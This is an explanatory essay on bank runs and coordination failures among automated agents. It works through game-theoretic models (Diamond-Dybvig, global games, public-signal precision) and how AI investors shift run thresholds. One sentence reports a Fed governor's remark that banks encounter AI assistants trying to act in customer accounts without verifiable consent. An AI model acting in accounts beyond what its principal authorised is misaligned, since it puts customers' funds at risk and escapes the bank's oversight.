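# Coordination failures among automated agents that react to each other and to expected intervention

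## The problem and the game behind it

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another they could have reached by all acting differently. Economists have studied such failures mostly among people, with the bank run as the standard example. Automated agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions for an owner who does not approve each one, can also fail to coordinate, because the best action for one program often depends on what the others will do. A program "expects" something only in the sense that its choice depends on an estimate, computed or learned, of what will happen. Most of the theory and evidence comes from finance.

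Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank and told a program managing the account to keep the money safe and earn a return. The bank has lent out the whole $10,000. The loans will bring in $15,000 if they run to maturity but only $10,000 if the bank calls them early. Anyone who withdraws early gets $120, and those who wait share whatever is left at the end. Twenty-five depositors need their cash early. If only they withdraw, the bank calls in $3,000 of loans to pay them, the remaining $7,000 grows to $10,500, and each of the 75 who waited gets $140. The bank is sound, and depositors who don't need cash early do better by waiting.

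Now suppose each of the 75 other programs expects everyone else to withdraw. The bank owes $12,000 but can raise only $10,000 at short notice, so it can pay 83 depositors in full and one in part, and the last 16 in the queue get nothing. A program that waits would also get nothing, so every program withdraws and the bank fails, even though no loan has gone bad. Depositors get $100 on average, when they could have had $120 or $140. The tipping point in this example is 50 withdrawals, above which withdrawing pays more than waiting.

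The dollar figures are illustrative, but the structure comes from Diamond and Dybvig (1983), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. They trace the weakness to the service that makes a bank useful, turning loans that nobody can sell quickly into deposits that anyone can withdraw at any time. A bank that paid early leavers no more than the called loans would fetch ($100 here) would be safe from runs, but it would give depositors nothing they could not get by holding the loans themselves. A shift in expectations tips a vulnerable bank from one outcome to the other, and Diamond and Dybvig write that this shift "could depend on almost anything".

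Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a software version of this in a speech in Milan in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), large banks already encounter AI assistants that try to act in customers' accounts, and the banks cannot verify the assistant or the customer's consent. Barr named no banks and gave no count of incidents. His warning about runs also applied to legitimate assistants. Until now a customer has had to order each transfer, but a program could spot a better rate elsewhere, or a sign of trouble, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar programs, a run could unfold in minutes. The evidence for this risk so far comes more from models and simulations than from any recorded run by such assistants.

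### The basic game

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a simpler game than the bank example above. A very large group of agents face a bank, a fund or a market under stress, and each chooses either to run (withdraw, sell or redeem now) or to stay (keep the position). Running pays 0 whatever happens. Staying costs c, such as the cost of financing the position, and returns b if the bank survives, where b is larger than c. The bank fails if the share of agents who run, a, exceeds its resilience, θ.

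| | Bank survives (a ≤ θ) | Bank fails (a > θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | b − c | −c |

The game leaves out the queue, so runners don't harm each other, only those who stay. It keeps the essential feature, that the value of staying depends on how many others stay.

In an example with b = 1, c = 0.5 and θ = 0.4, the bank can withstand the exit of 40% of the agents. If all stay, the bank survives and each agent gets 0.5, while an agent that ran instead would get 0. If all run, the bank fails and each agent gets 0, while an agent that stayed instead would get −0.5, because its single deposit would not save the bank. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria (Nash equilibria, in full) at the same θ, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own action. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, since agents stay if they expect the others to stay and run if they expect the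 others to run. "All run" is also a coordination failure, because every agent would have got 0.5 instead of 0 if all had stayed.

An agent does not need to be certain of a run to join one. If it puts the probability of failure at p, staying is worth b(1 − p) − c on average, which is 0.5 − p with these numbers, so it runs when p exceeds one half. With a higher cost of staying, say c = 0.8, it runs when p exceeds one fifth.

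Depositors' expectations about each other matter only when θ is at least 0 and less than 1, where a run and no run are both equilibria. If θ is below 0, the bank fails even when nobody runs, so running is best whatever the others do. If θ is 1 or more, the bank survives even when everybody runs, so staying is always best. These ranges also separate two explanations of runs, coordination failure and insolvency. Irving Fisher, whom Diamond and Dybvig cite for the contrasting view, argued in 1911 that depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover its debts. In the game, that corresponds to θ below 0, where a run is not a coordination failure because the bank would have failed anyway. Withdrawal records alone don't distinguish the two cases. Calling a run a coordination failure also requires knowing that the bank would have survived without it, which is often hard to establish for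 real banks.

When θ is between 0 and 1, the game as it stands does not determine which equilibrium will occur, but small private differences in what agents know about θ often leave only one.

The two equilibria arise from strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more attractive to each agent as more of the others take it. In the example, the payoff from running is 0.5 lower than from staying when no more than 40% of agents run, and 0.5 higher when more than 40% do. Cooper and John (1988) give the general form in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, using a term from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. If V(eᵢ, e) is the payoff of an agent that chooses the level eᵢ when everyone else chooses e, there is strategic complementarity when the cross-derivative V₁₂ is positive, meaning that a higher e raises what the agent gains from raising its own eᵢ. They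 distinguish this from spillovers, where the others' actions change an agent's payoff (V₂ is not zero) whether or not they change its best choice. A run does damage through spillovers, and it sustains itself because complementarity gives each agent more reason to run as others do.

Cooper and John stress that complementarity alone does not produce two equilibria. Suppose agents choose how much to withdraw instead of whether to withdraw. If each withdraws 50 cents more whenever all the others withdraw a dollar more, the reactions die out and there is only one equilibrium. A second equilibrium requires agents to react at least dollar for dollar at some level of withdrawals. Weaker reactions still multiply shocks. If a disturbance makes one agent withdraw an extra dollar, total withdrawals across the group rise by two dollars when the reaction is 50 cents per dollar, and by five when it is 80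 cents. Programs that respond strongly to each other can therefore amplify a small disturbance without any self-fulfilling panic.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting even when sure that the other will cooperate, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The run game differs because an agent that is sure the others will stay does better by staying too. If the agents all expect the good outcome, they can reach it without anyone giving up a private advantage.

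### How an agent reacts to the others

Programs can base their choices on the other programs' observed actions, predicted actions, or source code, and which of these they use matters.

An agent that reacts to observed actions responds after it sees withdrawals, or the prices and balances that withdrawals move. Some agent has to move first, and the outcome then depends on how visible the first moves are and how fast the others respond. Agents often observe each other indirectly. In the baseline simulations in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), each of fifteen depositors driven by language models sees its own position and the bank's public accounts from the previous round, but never what any other depositor did, so it reacts to the others' actions only through their effect on the bank.

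In the basic game, all agents move at once, so each has to predict what the others will do without observing them. A run can therefore start before anyone has withdrawn money from the bank. The predictions also depend on each other, since what agent A does depends on what A expects B to do, which depends on what B expects A to do. The game's two equilibria are the two outcomes in which the agents act on their predictions and those predictions turn out to be correct.

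If an automated agent can inspect the code that will make another agent's decision, it can in principle check that the other will stay, whereas people would have to guess or trust each other. This check depends on a guarantee that the inspected code is the code that runs. The circular dependence between their decisions also returns in a new form, because the second agent's choice may depend on its own reading of the first agent's code.

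Real agents can combine these. A treasury program might monitor a bank's published balances and also estimate how other treasury programs will respond to the same balances.

### Collusion, herding and shared error

Public discussion often confuses coordination failure with several other things that can make many programs act alike. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists herd-like trading, collusion and faster bank runs as separate items in Barr's speech. Fu and colleagues cite a classification by Hammond and others that treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as distinct risks.

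Colluding agents benefit themselves and harm somebody outside the group, such as customers who pay higher prices, whereas in a coordination failure the agents themselves lose. The two can arise in much the same way, which explains some of the confusion between them. Danielsson and Uthemann take an experiment by Calvano and colleagues as evidence that programs can coordinate without any message or agreement. In it, learning algorithms arrived at collusive prices using only prices that all of them could see. The same ability could lead a group to "all stay" or to "all run", and which of these results is a separate question.

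Herding, in the strict sense, is copying others because they may know more. For example, an agent sees withdrawals, infers that somebody has bad news about the bank, and withdraws as well. The others' actions give it information but need not affect its payoff. If every agent learned θ exactly, herding would stop because there would be nothing left to infer, but the coordination problem would remain, since "all run" is still an equilibrium at a known θ of 0.4.

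Correlated error can occur without agents reacting to each other. For example, thousands of copies of one model might misread the same press release in the same way and sell. Each copy has made a mistake, in the sense that it would have done better by acting differently even if the others had still sold. In a coordination failure, no single agent has made that kind of mistake, because running is the right choice once the others run. Infobae reports that Barr was concerned that many traders with similar models could react to the same news at the same moment. That might be correlated error, a correct common response, or something else.

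The categories overlap in practice. If many copies of a model wrongly judge a sound bank to be failing and withdraw, they may push *a* above θ. Then even a program that read the accounts correctly should withdraw. Better models would prevent the misreading but would not by themselves remove the second equilibrium that made it so damaging.

### Kinds of agent

A rule-based program follows rules a person wrote in advance, such as "withdraw if the bank's share price falls by 10% in a day". It has no model of the other agents beyond what its author built into the rule. Two such programs can still trigger each other if one's action meets the other's condition.

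A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error. For each situation, it stores a number for each action, which is a rough estimate of that action's payoff so far. It usually picks the action with the highest number, but occasionally tries another. After each try, it moves that action's number part of the way towards the payoff it received. Suppose the number for staying is 0.5 and the agent moves it one tenth of the way each time. If the bank fails and the payoff is −0.5, the number drops to 0.4. After seven failures in a row, it is below 0, the value of running, and the agent switches to running. The agent has no model of the other agents, and anything it "expects" of them comes only from past payoffs. Once it has switched, it can find out whether staying has become safe again only when it experiments.

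An LLM agent is a large language model that receives a text description of the situation and answers with an action. In the simulations of Fu and colleagues, it gives a probability of withdrawing, and the simulator uses that probability to draw the action. Its answers can reflect what its training text contained about banks and panics, so its first answer may already depend on assumptions about the other depositors. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning agents with LLM agents in simulations. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to extreme run-like episodes, while the LLM agents ran less and behaved less predictably. Predicting which equilibrium a group will reach therefore requires knowing what kind of AI agents it contains.

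### Why the authority belongs inside the game

So far the bank has had no outside help. In practice, a central bank, regulator or exchange (an authority, for short) may lend to it, guarantee its deposits or halt withdrawals, and agents take this into account before it happens. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can rule out runs. Depositors who are sure of being paid have no reason to hurry, and the bank no longer has to call in more loans as more people withdraw. If the insurance works this way, the insurer doesn't have to pay anything.

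In the basic game, beliefs about a rescue can determine whether a general run is an equilibrium. If an agent is certain that all the others will run, and believes that the authority will rescue the bank with probability q, its expected payoff from staying is qb − c, or q − 0.5 with the numbers used above. At q = 0.6 this is 0.1, so the agent stays even if all the others run, and "all run" is no longer an equilibrium. At q = 0.4 it is −0.1, and the bad equilibrium remains. Only the belief differs between the two cases; the bank is the same, and the authority has spent nothing. Expected intervention can also encourage a run, because an agent that expects a freeze on withdrawals at some unknown moment has a reason to get out before it.

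Programs have difficulty estimating q. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that past data cannot provide an estimate, because policymakers keep their intentions ambiguous on purpose, the senior people rotate, and they often do not know how they will respond until they see the particular crisis. This argument is strongest for programs that learn only from historical records. An LLM agent can also estimate q from statutes and speeches, but if the text is deliberately ambiguous, different models may reach different values, or many copies of one model may reach the same wrong value. If a run can take minutes, q has to cover both whether the authority wants to act and whether it can act in time.

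## Models of runs: how private information selects one outcome

The bank in the earlier example is a special case of a model with three dates. In Diamond and Dybvig's general version, every depositor puts in one unit at date 0 and the bank invests it. Each unit returns R (more than 1) at date 2, or only the original unit if the bank calls it back at date 1. At date 1, a fraction t of depositors privately learn that they need the money now, and the bank pays r₁ to anyone who withdraws then. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each of the others receives, at date 2,

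R(1 − r₁f) / (1 − f),

or nothing if the early payments exhaust the bank. The example had R = 1.5, r₁ = 1.2 and t = 0.25.

The bank promises more than 1 because depositors dislike risk and don't know at date 0 when they will need their money. The best contract pays more than 1 to those who turn out to need their money early and less than R to those who can wait. That outcome is an equilibrium, but a run is also an equilibrium for any r₁ above 1, and it leaves depositors worse off than if they had held the investment themselves.

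Nobody would deposit if they were sure a run was coming. Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough, and that an event everyone observes could decide between the two equilibria. Their examples are a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast and "sunspots", the economists' term for an event with no bearing on the bank. But the model doesn't determine the probability of a run, so as long as both equilibria remain, a bank can't use it to work out whether a higher r₁ or stronger assets would make a run less likely.

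### From two equilibria to one

In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin trace this gap to two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the bank's strength is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The second is that each agent, in equilibrium, is certain of what the others will do. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme had relaxed the first assumption in 1993, with a game in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays 0. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both players know it, "both invest" and "neither invests" are equilibria. If each player instead sees θ with a small private error, only one equilibrium remains, however small the error is. In that equilibrium, a player invests when its signal is above ½. Economists call such a game a global game, and in 1998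 Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency attacks.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for the basic run game, in which staying costs c and returns b if the bank survives. Suppose every value of θ is equally likely before the signals arrive. Each agent then sees a signal x equal to θ plus an independent error distributed uniformly between −σ/2 and σ/2.

Suppose also that agents run when their signal is at or below some cutoff x* and otherwise stay. If the bank's true resilience is θ, the share that runs is

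a(θ) = ½ + (x* − θ)/σ,

with 0 and 1 as limits. Fewer agents run on stronger banks, so there is exactly one resilience θ* at which the share that runs equals the share the bank can withstand: a(θ*) = θ*. Banks below θ* fail, and the rest survive.

An agent with a signal of exactly x* knows only that θ lies between x* − σ/2 and x* + σ/2, with every value equally likely. If θ is at the bottom of that range, all the other signals are below x*, so everyone runs. If θ is at the top, nobody runs, and the share of runners falls linearly in between. The agent therefore regards every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It has learned something about the bank, but has no idea whether it is more or less optimistic than the other agents.

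The bank survives if the share of runners is no more than θ*. Since every share is equally likely, the probability of survival is θ* itself, and staying is worth bθ* − c on average. An agent at the cutoff must be indifferent between this and the 0 it gets from running. So

θ* = c/b.

The threshold doesn't depend on σ, the size of the error. Morris and Shin prove that the shape of the error's distribution doesn't matter either, and that the result holds approximately for other prior beliefs about θ if the errors are small. Danielsson and Uthemann use the same threshold as the starting point for their analysis of AI in financial markets.

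With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If σ = 0.1, everybody runs on a bank with θ = 0.4, and it fails. At θ = 0.48, 70% run and the bank still fails. At θ = 0.52, 30% run and the bank survives, so everyone who ran gave up 0.5 unnecessarily. From θ = 0.55 upwards, nobody runs. Raising the cost of staying to 0.8 moves the threshold to 0.8.

| Resilience | If everyone knows θ exactly | With private signals, c/b = 0.5 | Coordination failure? |
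|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Bank fails | Bank fails | No, it would fail anyway |
| 0 to 0.5 | Either outcome | Bank fails | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either outcome | Bank survives | No |
| 1 or more | Bank survives | Bank survives | No |

An institution with θ of at least 0 but below c/b is sound and fails only because of fear. Private information therefore removes the uncertainty about which outcome occurs but does not prevent coordination failure, and it makes failure certain for a bank with θ = 0.4.

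### Why the cutoff holds

The derivation assumed that agents use a cutoff. Morris and Shin show that no other behaviour survives when agents repeatedly rule out actions that could not be best given anything the others might still do. With the numbers above, an agent with a signal below 0 runs even if it is sure that nobody else will, because the bank is more likely than not to be insolvent. An agent with a signal just above 0 knows that some of the others may have signals below 0 and will run, which makes running best for it too, up to a signal of about 0.045. The next round raises this limit to 0.087, the one after to 0.124, and later rounds bring it closer and closer to 0.5. Starting from the strongest banks, the same argument shows that agents with signals above 1 stay, then those above 0.955, then those above 0.913, and so on down to 0.5.

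A bank with θ = 0.4 is far from insolvent, and with errors of at most 0.05 every agent knows it. It fails because the agents would run on much weaker banks, which affects their decision about this one only through this chain of beliefs about beliefs.

Morris and Shin point out that a depositor or a program can reach the same choice with a very simple rule: estimate θ from the signal, treat every share of runners as equally likely, and take the best action given that belief. At an estimate of 0.4, staying is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent runs. In a game with two agents, the corresponding belief is that the other is equally likely to take either action, and this favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. With many agents, it matters that the belief covers every share, because an agent that simply assumed half the others would run would stay at any bank with θ above 0.5, whatever staying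 cost.

Morris and Shin discuss whether the two players in the investment game could avoid the bad outcome by telling each other what they have seen. If a player that doesn't invest gains nothing when the other one does, both can announce their signals truthfully and invest whenever that is best for the pair. If the player that doesn't invest does gain, each player wants the other to invest regardless of its own plans, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. A bank that pays withdrawals in order of arrival is like the second case, because a depositor in the queue benefits if others don't withdraw.

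### What moves the threshold

Once a model has a single threshold, we can work out what raises or lowers it. Morris and Shin consider lenders who can either renew a loan, which pays 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and 0 if it fails, or refuse and take collateral worth κ. The threshold for failure is proportional to κ. Better collateral gives lenders more when the project fails, but it also makes refusing more attractive, so the project fails in more states. For the numbers they plot, the formula gives debt a value in advance of 0.50 with no collateral, but only about 0.22 with collateral of 0.2.

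Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, whose model Morris and Shin summarise, did the same for Diamond and Dybvig's bank by letting the loan return R vary and giving depositors private signals about it. Under the simplifying assumption that depositors care only about their average payoff, their condition determines whether there is a run in the earlier example. If the bank promises $120 to those who withdraw early, depositors run unless each dollar of loans will return at least about $2.21. The bank's loans return $1.50, so it fails. If it promised $105, the loans would need to return only about $1.31, and there would be no run. A bank that offers more insurance to people who need cash early therefore needs stronger assets to avoid a run.

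This model needs a separate proof because strategic complementarity fails over part of the range. Once a run has exhausted the bank's funds, additional runners only reduce each runner's payment, so running becomes less attractive as more join. Goldstein and Pauzner still find a single equilibrium, but they assume uniformly distributed errors, and Morris and Shin did not know whether the full result holds for other distributions.

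In the currency version, speculators decide whether to sell a currency whose exchange rate the authority has fixed. Larger reserves make a collapse less likely because they let the authority withstand more sellers. When the errors in speculators' private information are very small, Morris and Shin attribute all of this effect to the speculators' choices. Reserves change the states in which speculators attack, but play no significant part in defeating attacks.

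### Public information

A bank's published accounts or a central bank's statement reach everyone at once, and this undermines the reasoning behind the threshold. Suppose a public signal puts θ at 0.5 and an agent's own signal is 0.4. The agent now has reason to think that most of the others saw a better signal, so it no longer regards every share of runners as equally likely, and the others know this. If the public signal is precise enough, it can coordinate the agents as exact common knowledge did in the original game, and several equilibria return.

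Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, derive the exact condition for normally distributed errors. Let αₓ be the precision of the private signals and α_z that of the public signal z, where precision means 1 divided by the variance. As before, the share that runs at θ* must equal θ*, and an agent at the cutoff must put the probability of survival at c/b. (They write c for the cost of attacking, so their formulas have 1 − c where this game has c/b.) Combining the two conditions gives

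Φ⁻¹(θ*) − (α_z/√αₓ)θ* = √(1 + α_z/αₓ) · Φ⁻¹(c/b) − (α_z/√αₓ)z,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Only the left side contains θ*. Its first term rises with θ*, and the slope is never less than √(2π), the value it takes at θ* = ½. The second term pulls the left side down at the constant rate α_z/√αₓ. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every public signal if and only if

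α_z/√αₓ ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

When the ratio is higher, the left side falls over a middle stretch, and for some public signals three thresholds solve the equation.

Private signals with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a precision of 100, and a public signal with a standard deviation of 0.25 has a precision of 16. The ratio of public precision to the square root of private precision is then 1.6, and there is one equilibrium. If the public standard deviation falls to 0.15, the ratio rises to 4.4. With c/b = 0.5 and a public signal of 0.5, thresholds of about 0.016, 0.5 and 0.984 are then all equilibria. A bank with θ = 0.4 survives under the lowest threshold and fails under the other two. Each agent's private signal is still more accurate than the public one in this case, so greater private accuracy does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Halving the private standard deviation to 0.05 would lower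 the ratio to 2.2 and restore uniqueness.

The limit of 2.51 is specific to this game. In Morris and Shin's investment game, the limit is about 3.5 when private errors are small, though the same ratio determines whether the equilibrium is unique. Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, studied what happens as both kinds of signal become increasingly precise. The equilibria of the common-knowledge game return if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private variance, as the ratio implies. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI agents to increase the weight of shared information.

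Public news also has an outsized effect when the equilibrium is unique. With a ratio of 1.6, a fall in the public signal from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.78, even though an agent that combines its signals correctly gives the public one a weight of only 14% in its estimate of θ. Agents run at much stronger banks because each knows that all the others have seen the same bad news. Morris and Shin suggest that this could explain why markets appear to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little new information.

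The evidence they cite for this effect is indirect. Michael Chwe studied advertising during the Super Bowl, where the price per viewer is unusually high. He found that the advertisers who paid extra for large audiences sold goods that people want partly because others buy them, such as computers and beer, rather than goods like batteries. This fits the theory, but advertising is a very different setting from a bank run.

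### Prices as public signals

The uniqueness condition treats the two precisions as independent. Angeletos and Werning object that much of the public information in a crisis comes from the agents themselves. In the months before Argentina's 2001–2002 crisis, for instance, people making decisions closely followed bank deposits and the peso's forward rate, both of which reflected what other people were doing.

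In their model, agents trade an asset whose payoff depends on θ, see the price, and then decide whether to attack. The price equals θ plus an error with standard deviation γσ_εσₓ², where γ is the traders' risk aversion, σ_ε measures random variation in the asset's supply, and σₓ is the standard deviation of the private signals. Better-informed traders face less risk, so they trade more strongly on what they know, and the price tracks θ more closely. Doubling the precision of private signals quadruples the precision of the price. This raises the ratio α_z/√αₓ by a factor of about 2.8, whereas with a fixed public signal the ratio would fall. Sufficiently accurate private information therefore guarantees several equilibria, which reverses the standard result.

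The price never reveals θ exactly in this model, so the result does not depend on the market restoring common knowledge. It also holds in a version with no market, where agents see a noisy signal of how many others are attacking, which is closer to the situation of depositors watching a bank's withdrawals. Where the equilibrium is still unique, more accurate information makes the outcome more sensitive to random shifts in the price.

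Angeletos and Werning show that how far this objection applies depends on how people trade. If traders are indifferent to risk but pay rising costs on larger trades, their trading responds less strongly to better information, and the precision of the price grows more slowly. Very accurate private signals then lead to a single equilibrium again if the asset's payoff depends only on θ. There are still multiple equilibria under these trading costs if the payoff depends on the size of the attack. Applying the theory to a real market therefore requires knowing how strongly orders respond to better information and what the traded asset pays in a crisis.

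### Dependence on the assumed uncertainty

A more basic objection to global games is that different kinds of small error in agents' private information can select different outcomes, so knowing only that the error is small does not determine which outcome occurs.

Suppose, for example, that every agent estimates θ accurately but believes that everyone else's estimate is 0.05 higher than its own. An agent with an estimate above 1 stays whatever the others do. An agent with an estimate of 0.98 thinks the others are at 1.03 and will stay, so it stays too. The same reasoning extends to successively lower estimates, so agents stay at every bank with θ above 0. If each agent instead believes that the others' estimates are 0.05 lower, the reasoning starts with the insolvent banks and extends to successively higher estimates, so agents run at every bank with θ below 1. Agents in the two cases have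 the same estimates of every bank and differ only in a small error about each other's estimates.

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows more generally that, if the set of possible payoffs and beliefs is rich enough, any rationalizable action can be made the only rationalizable one by an arbitrarily small change in beliefs. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the others that is itself consistent with their being rational. At θ = 0.4, with common knowledge, both running and staying are rationalizable. The only predictions that survive every such change in beliefs are those that hold for all rationalizable actions, and these need no theory of selection. In the run game, the only such predictions would be that insolvent banks fail and that banks able to withstand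 a full run survive.

Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this test is often too demanding. The richness condition in effect drops all assumptions of common knowledge about payoffs, but in many settings agents do have some. This objection is weaker for runs than it might be elsewhere, because the example above needed only the possibility that the bank is insolvent or invulnerable, and the global-games argument also needs both possibilities.

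A narrower defence fits runs better. In Carlsson and van Damme's result for two players, and Morris and Shin's for many identical ones, the selected outcome does not depend on the distribution of the private errors, as long as agents understand correctly how the errors arise. Systematic mistakes about other agents can still change the outcome. But Morris and Shin also cite a currency model by Corsetti and colleagues, with one large trader and many small ones, in which the outcome depends on which side has the better information.

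In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2025) replace the assumed error with learning. Their agents act repeatedly and keep receiving private information, and each period's payoff depends on how many agents took the risky action (keeping a deposit, say) in the period before. The original global game is the special case in which agents get one signal and learn nothing more. The rounds of elimination that raised the cutoff from 0.045 to 0.087 and beyond then correspond to successive periods, in which agents respond to what the others have just done. Some evidence from real runs fits this model. Koh and colleagues cite Iyer and Puri's analysis of minute-by-minute data from an Indian bank, where depositors' decisions to run depended partly on how many others they believed had already run.

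Koh and colleagues find that the agents end up taking the risk-dominant action if and only if learning is slow, meaning that the precision of their estimates grows more slowly than the square of time. Learning from a steady stream of independent signals is slow, because precision grows only in proportion to time. Learning is fast if agents meet at random and each learns everything the other knows, since precision can then double every period. With fast learning, an early wave of withdrawals can sustain itself at a bank where slow learners would have ended up leaving their money in. Programs that pool what they observe would be closer to the fast case than depositors who each wait for their own news.

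## Models with machine participants: precision, shared data and speed

The models of runs described so far do not distinguish between people and programs. Danielsson and Uthemann add this distinction to the basic run game by assuming that a share µ of the investors are AI systems and the rest are people. They assume that AI investors maximise their payoffs just as people do, so the game stays the same. The AI investors have better private information than people, rely more on information they all share, and are more likely to get out when they try.

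### Better private information

More accurate private signals leave the threshold at c/b but change how many agents run on each side of it. In the earlier example, with c/b = 0.5 and signal errors spread over a range of 0.1, 70% of agents ran at θ = 0.48 and 30% at θ = 0.52. If the range shrinks to 0.01, all agents run at 0.48 and none run at 0.52. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI makes runs all-or-nothing. They expect it to smooth out small disturbances and make severe crises worse.

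Within the game, however, the change is an improvement, because the same banks fail as before and fewer agents make the wrong choice. Once the signals are accurate enough, no agents stay at θ = 0.48 or run at θ = 0.52, where 30% did before in each case. A complete run does more harm than a 70% run only through effects the payoffs leave out, such as asset prices that fall further as more agents sell.

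Another omission is the time an authority needs to react. Suppose θ falls slowly from 0.6 to 0.5. With the less accurate signals, withdrawals begin at 0.55 and reach 20% at 0.53, which a central bank might notice. With the more accurate signals, nobody withdraws until θ has fallen to 0.505.

It is also unclear whether AI systems have better private information in a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann cite studies in which machine learning predicted crises well, but add that it may not do as well with crises unlike earlier ones. They also argue that AI is least reliable when decisions matter most, which they call wrong-way risk. Firms come to trust a system because it does routine work well, then depend on it in a crisis, even though past data contain little about crises. If so, private signals get worse when a run is possible, and the run would be less complete than this mechanism implies.

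### Shared data and similar models

Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to give more weight to public signals because these systems learn from overlapping data and have similar designs. Many institutions buy market data from the same vendors, such as Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, and regulators impose common data requirements. The largest banks can afford to build their own systems, but mid-sized ones have to choose from a few suppliers. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) adds that models anyone can download only partly solve the problem, since their developers train them on much the same data.

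The model represents this as a rise in the ratio of the private signal's error to the public signal's error. But the equilibrium is unique only if a different quantity, the public precision divided by the square root of the private precision, is at most about 2.5. The difference matters because AI could plausibly improve both kinds of information together.

Suppose the private precision is 100 and the public precision is 10. The ratio of the public precision to the square root of the private precision is 10/√100 = 1, which is below the limit, so there is one equilibrium. If both precisions increase ninefold, the ratio rises to 90/√900 = 3, which is above the limit. An agent still gives the public signal a weight of only 1/11 in its estimate of θ, but with c/b = 0.5 and a public signal of 0.5, thresholds of about 0.14, 0.5 and 0.86 are all equilibria.

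This happens because an agent also uses the public signal to judge how pessimistic it is compared with the others. The public signal shifts the agent's estimate of the others' signals by the same amount as before the improvement. But those signals are now a third as far apart, so the shift has three times the effect on the agent's guess about how many others are more pessimistic.

In this example, several equilibria exist only if the public signal falls between about 0.47 and 0.53. Outside that range there is one threshold, but it has become much more sensitive to the public signal. Before the improvement, a public signal of 0.4 put the threshold at about 0.57, and a bank with θ = 0.6 survived. Afterwards, the same signal puts the threshold at about 0.95, and that bank fails. However, the improvement also reduces the chance that the public signal is at least 0.2 too low, as it is here, from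 26% to 3%. These figures depend on normally distributed errors, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann assume errors with a fixed maximum and give no numerical limit.

Wrong-way risk would make multiple equilibria more likely. If private precision fell to a quarter of its normal level in a crisis and public precision stayed the same, the quantity that determines whether there are multiple equilibria would double.

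Similar models create a public signal in this sense only if each agent can identify which part of its information the others share. Suppose every program's reading of a bank contains the same hidden error, which no program can separate from the rest of its reading. Each program still cannot tell whether its reading is more or less pessimistic than the others', so the argument for a single threshold still roughly holds. If this correlated error makes every bank look 0.05 weaker than it is, banks with resilience up to about 0.55 fail, instead of up to 0.5. For the coordinating effect to occur as well, the programs would have to take into account that others are using the same model or data feed. This seems plausible for a widely used feed, but much less so for a flaw nobody has noticed.

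The limited experimental evidence doesn't clearly support the idea that programs rely more on what others know. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a study by Hansen and Lee (2025) that repeated a herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. The models followed their private signal in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which a trader ignores its own signal and follows the others, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join profitable cascades but still passed up most of them. The weight a program gives to other traders therefore depends partly on its operator's instructions.

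Hansen and Lee also found an error that similar models might well share. They swapped the colours of the signals, so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, but left the stated probabilities unchanged. About a quarter of all decisions were then clear mistakes, such as buying on bad news. This also counts against the assumption that an AI investor simply maximises its payoff. Unlike the experiment, which tested what traders infer from each other's trades, a run game also rewards agents for doing what the others do.

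### Faster exit

In the model, speed means a better chance of getting out. A person who tries to run succeeds with probability p and otherwise gets the same payoff as someone who stayed. An AI investor who tries to run always succeeds. Danielsson and Uthemann take the resulting threshold from a general result by Sakovics and Steiner (2012), but we can also derive it by counting only the exits that succeed.

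If everybody tries to leave, all the AI investors get out, and so does a fraction p of the people. Successful exits then amount to

m = (1 − µ)p + µ.

If only a share s of the investors tries, with the same share in both groups, successful exits amount to s × m.

A failed attempt costs a person nothing extra, so people and AI investors face the same question, whether staying is worth more than 0 on average. They therefore use the same cutoff, and an investor at that cutoff must put the bank's chance of survival at c/b. As before, this investor regards every share s from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes every amount of successful exits from 0 to m equally likely. The bank survives if they don't exceed θ*, and the probability of that is θ*/m. Setting this equal to c/b gives

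θ* = (c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the results are:

| Share of AI investors (µ) | Successful exits if everyone tries (m) | Threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A bank with θ = 0.35 survives when all its investors are people and fails when half of them are AI systems.

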